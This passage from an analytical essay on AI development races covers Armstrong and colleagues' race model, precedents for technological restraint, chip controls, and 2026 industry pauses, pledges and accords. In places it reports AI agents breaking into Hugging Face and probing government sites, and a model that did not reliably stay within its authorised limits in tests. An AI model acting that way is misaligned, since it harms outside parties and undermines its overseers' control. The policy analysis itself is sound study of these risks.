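Every team would prefer that all of them take full precautions. With two teams, each would then have an expected payoff of 1/2, instead of the 1/4 it gets from winning half the time and succeeding in half of those wins. But either could then gain by being slightly less careful, so neither can safely rely on the other without a way to enforce an agreement.

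What the teams know about one another also matters. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.5. By dropping every precaution, a team can make up for the largest possible difference in capability when $\mu = 1$, but for only a sixth of that difference when $\mu = 6$.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
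| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

In this model, development is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, even if it is extremely capable.

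More teams usually mean more risk, but the third and fourth columns show an exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams, because there is less chance that all of them are weak.

The model suggests that abstaining can reduce the risk. In the case without information, with $\mu$ and $e$ both 1, the risk falls from 80% to 75% when one of five teams leaves, and from 67% to 50% when one of three does. By the same formula, a third team that joins a race between two to make it safer raises the risk from 50% to 67%, unless it can resist the incentives that drive the others.

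The model can't show that construction is inevitable either, because it assumes that no team can stay out and no government can stop them all. It also assumes that enough caution makes any project safe. If Cohen is right, nobody yet knows how to make a powerful reward maximiser safe, so the highest available $s$ may be far below 1. That would also reduce the gain from beating a rival, $s \times e$, and a team sure of disaster whoever won would have no reason to race.

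Teams disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic one has the strongest reason to continue. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They note that friendlier teams could also agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow.

### Technologies that people held back

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that many people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously considering it. She points out that people often refrain from developing technologies that look valuable. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering and much medical research. US regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about half a million people a year.

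Grace also questions whether the incentive to build dangerous AI is as strong as it looks. A machine that would kill its makers is not in their interest, however much money they expect to earn first. They may be acting on a mistaken belief about the risk, which is easier to change than an interest.

Her examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable and possible. How much they show about AI depends on why restraint worked in each case.

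| Technology | What happened | Main difference from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments. Research resumed under guidelines after the Asilomar conference of 1975 | A small profession with little money at stake |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme | Limited military value and almost no civilian market for the weapons |
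| Nuclear weapons | In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today | They need rare materials that inspectors can track |
| Editing the genes of human embryos | He Jiankui announced the birth of edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison | Little immediate profit and widespread revulsion |

The closest precedent for a voluntary pause by AI researchers is the biologists' pause on recombinant DNA research, which lasted less than a year. It succeeded because the biologists used the time to agree on precautions. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that restraint can last for decades even when governments badly want a technology, although restraint did not prevent the weapons from being built.

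Another difference, according to *Plan B for strong AI* (Bess, 2020), is that people know from experience what a nuclear bomb does to a city and how many people a pandemic can kill, but nobody has seen what happens when the first superintelligent AI appears. Restraint is easier to organise after a disaster that people can picture, but the first such disaster with AI might leave no opportunity to organise it.

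A ban on dangerous reward maximisers would have to be much more reliable than the ban on editing embryos, which remained in place after one violation. Suppose 50 groups could build such an agent and each has an independent 2% chance per year of breaking the ban. The probability that at least one breaks it in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five groups, it is about 10%. A lasting ban would therefore require keeping the number of capable groups small.

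### Scarce chips and falling costs

For now, the best way to limit who trains the largest models is to control advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The largest training runs also need data centres that are hard to hide because they use hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A few governments could therefore enforce such limits, much as inspectors limit who enriches uranium.

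The comparison gets weaker over time, because progress in AI doesn't come only from buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each calculation about three times as effective. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The following table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if governments held back some of these factors.

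| What continues to grow | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment, chip performance and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
| Chip performance and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 6.3 years |

On these figures, freezing both investment and chip performance would roughly double the wait. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need chips to test new ideas. But to stop the growth, governments would have to restrict the research itself, which is close to Bostrom's condition that development effectively ceases. Research is much harder to inspect than a chip factory, because a better algorithm can be sent by email.

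Falling costs also increase the number of groups that a ban would have to cover. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computation for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and about $15,000 in eight. If the first dangerous reward maximiser cost $1 billion to run, only a few companies and governments could afford it, but eight years later a small laboratory could.

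These trends may not continue, and Genewein and colleagues stress that their estimates are uncertain. If the trends do continue, chip controls can delay the danger for years but not permanently. That delay would still be very valuable if researchers could use it to develop safer designs, or to build defences that make a single violation survivable. Governments would also have to lower any legal threshold based on training compute as algorithms improved.

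### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In 2026 several leading companies said openly that competition limited how careful they could be. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

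This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model that, when capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. It is also strong evidence against relying on a company's promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic had presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, yet it gave up the promise before any law or rival forced it to.

The events of the summer are evidence against inevitability. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on RL intended for the deployment of its latest models. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

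So frontier developers can stop some of their most valuable work, even while rivals continue. But the pauses were short, covered only part of each company's training, and followed incidents in the companies' own systems. A company whose agents attack outsiders has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Those reasons would be much weaker for an agent that behaved well in every test, which is the case that worries Cohen most.

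Some people inside the industry wanted more than temporary fixes. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, appeared in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally.

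The news agency ANI (2026) described the replies in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

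The replies make the third premise look less like an unchangeable fact. Competitors who all say they would prefer to go more slowly are in the same position as the two teams that would each do better if both took full precautions. But nobody gave up any training by endorsing the essay. Evaluators burden a company much less than a slower pace would, which may explain why this was the proposal that Anthropic and OpenAI were prepared to act on alone.

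Later in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The condition for resuming is stricter than a fixed-length pause, but OpenAI decides when it has met that condition.

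A government could turn such decisions into rules that also bind competitors, but President Trump showed no wish to do so. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the companies are to supervise themselves.

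An accord of this kind could still make later restrictions easier. Auditors might discover whether a company is training agents with long horizons, which inspectors would need to know to enforce a ban like the one Cohen and his colleagues proposed in *Science*. But the accord doesn't solve the problem in the race model, because a company that cuts its precautions faces no penalty as large as its gain from winning.

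The usual objection to stronger American rules is that China would go ahead anyway. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Neither has agreed to limit what it builds. A shared channel could still reduce the enmity that drives the race, and if they later wanted limits, they would already have people assigned to discuss them.
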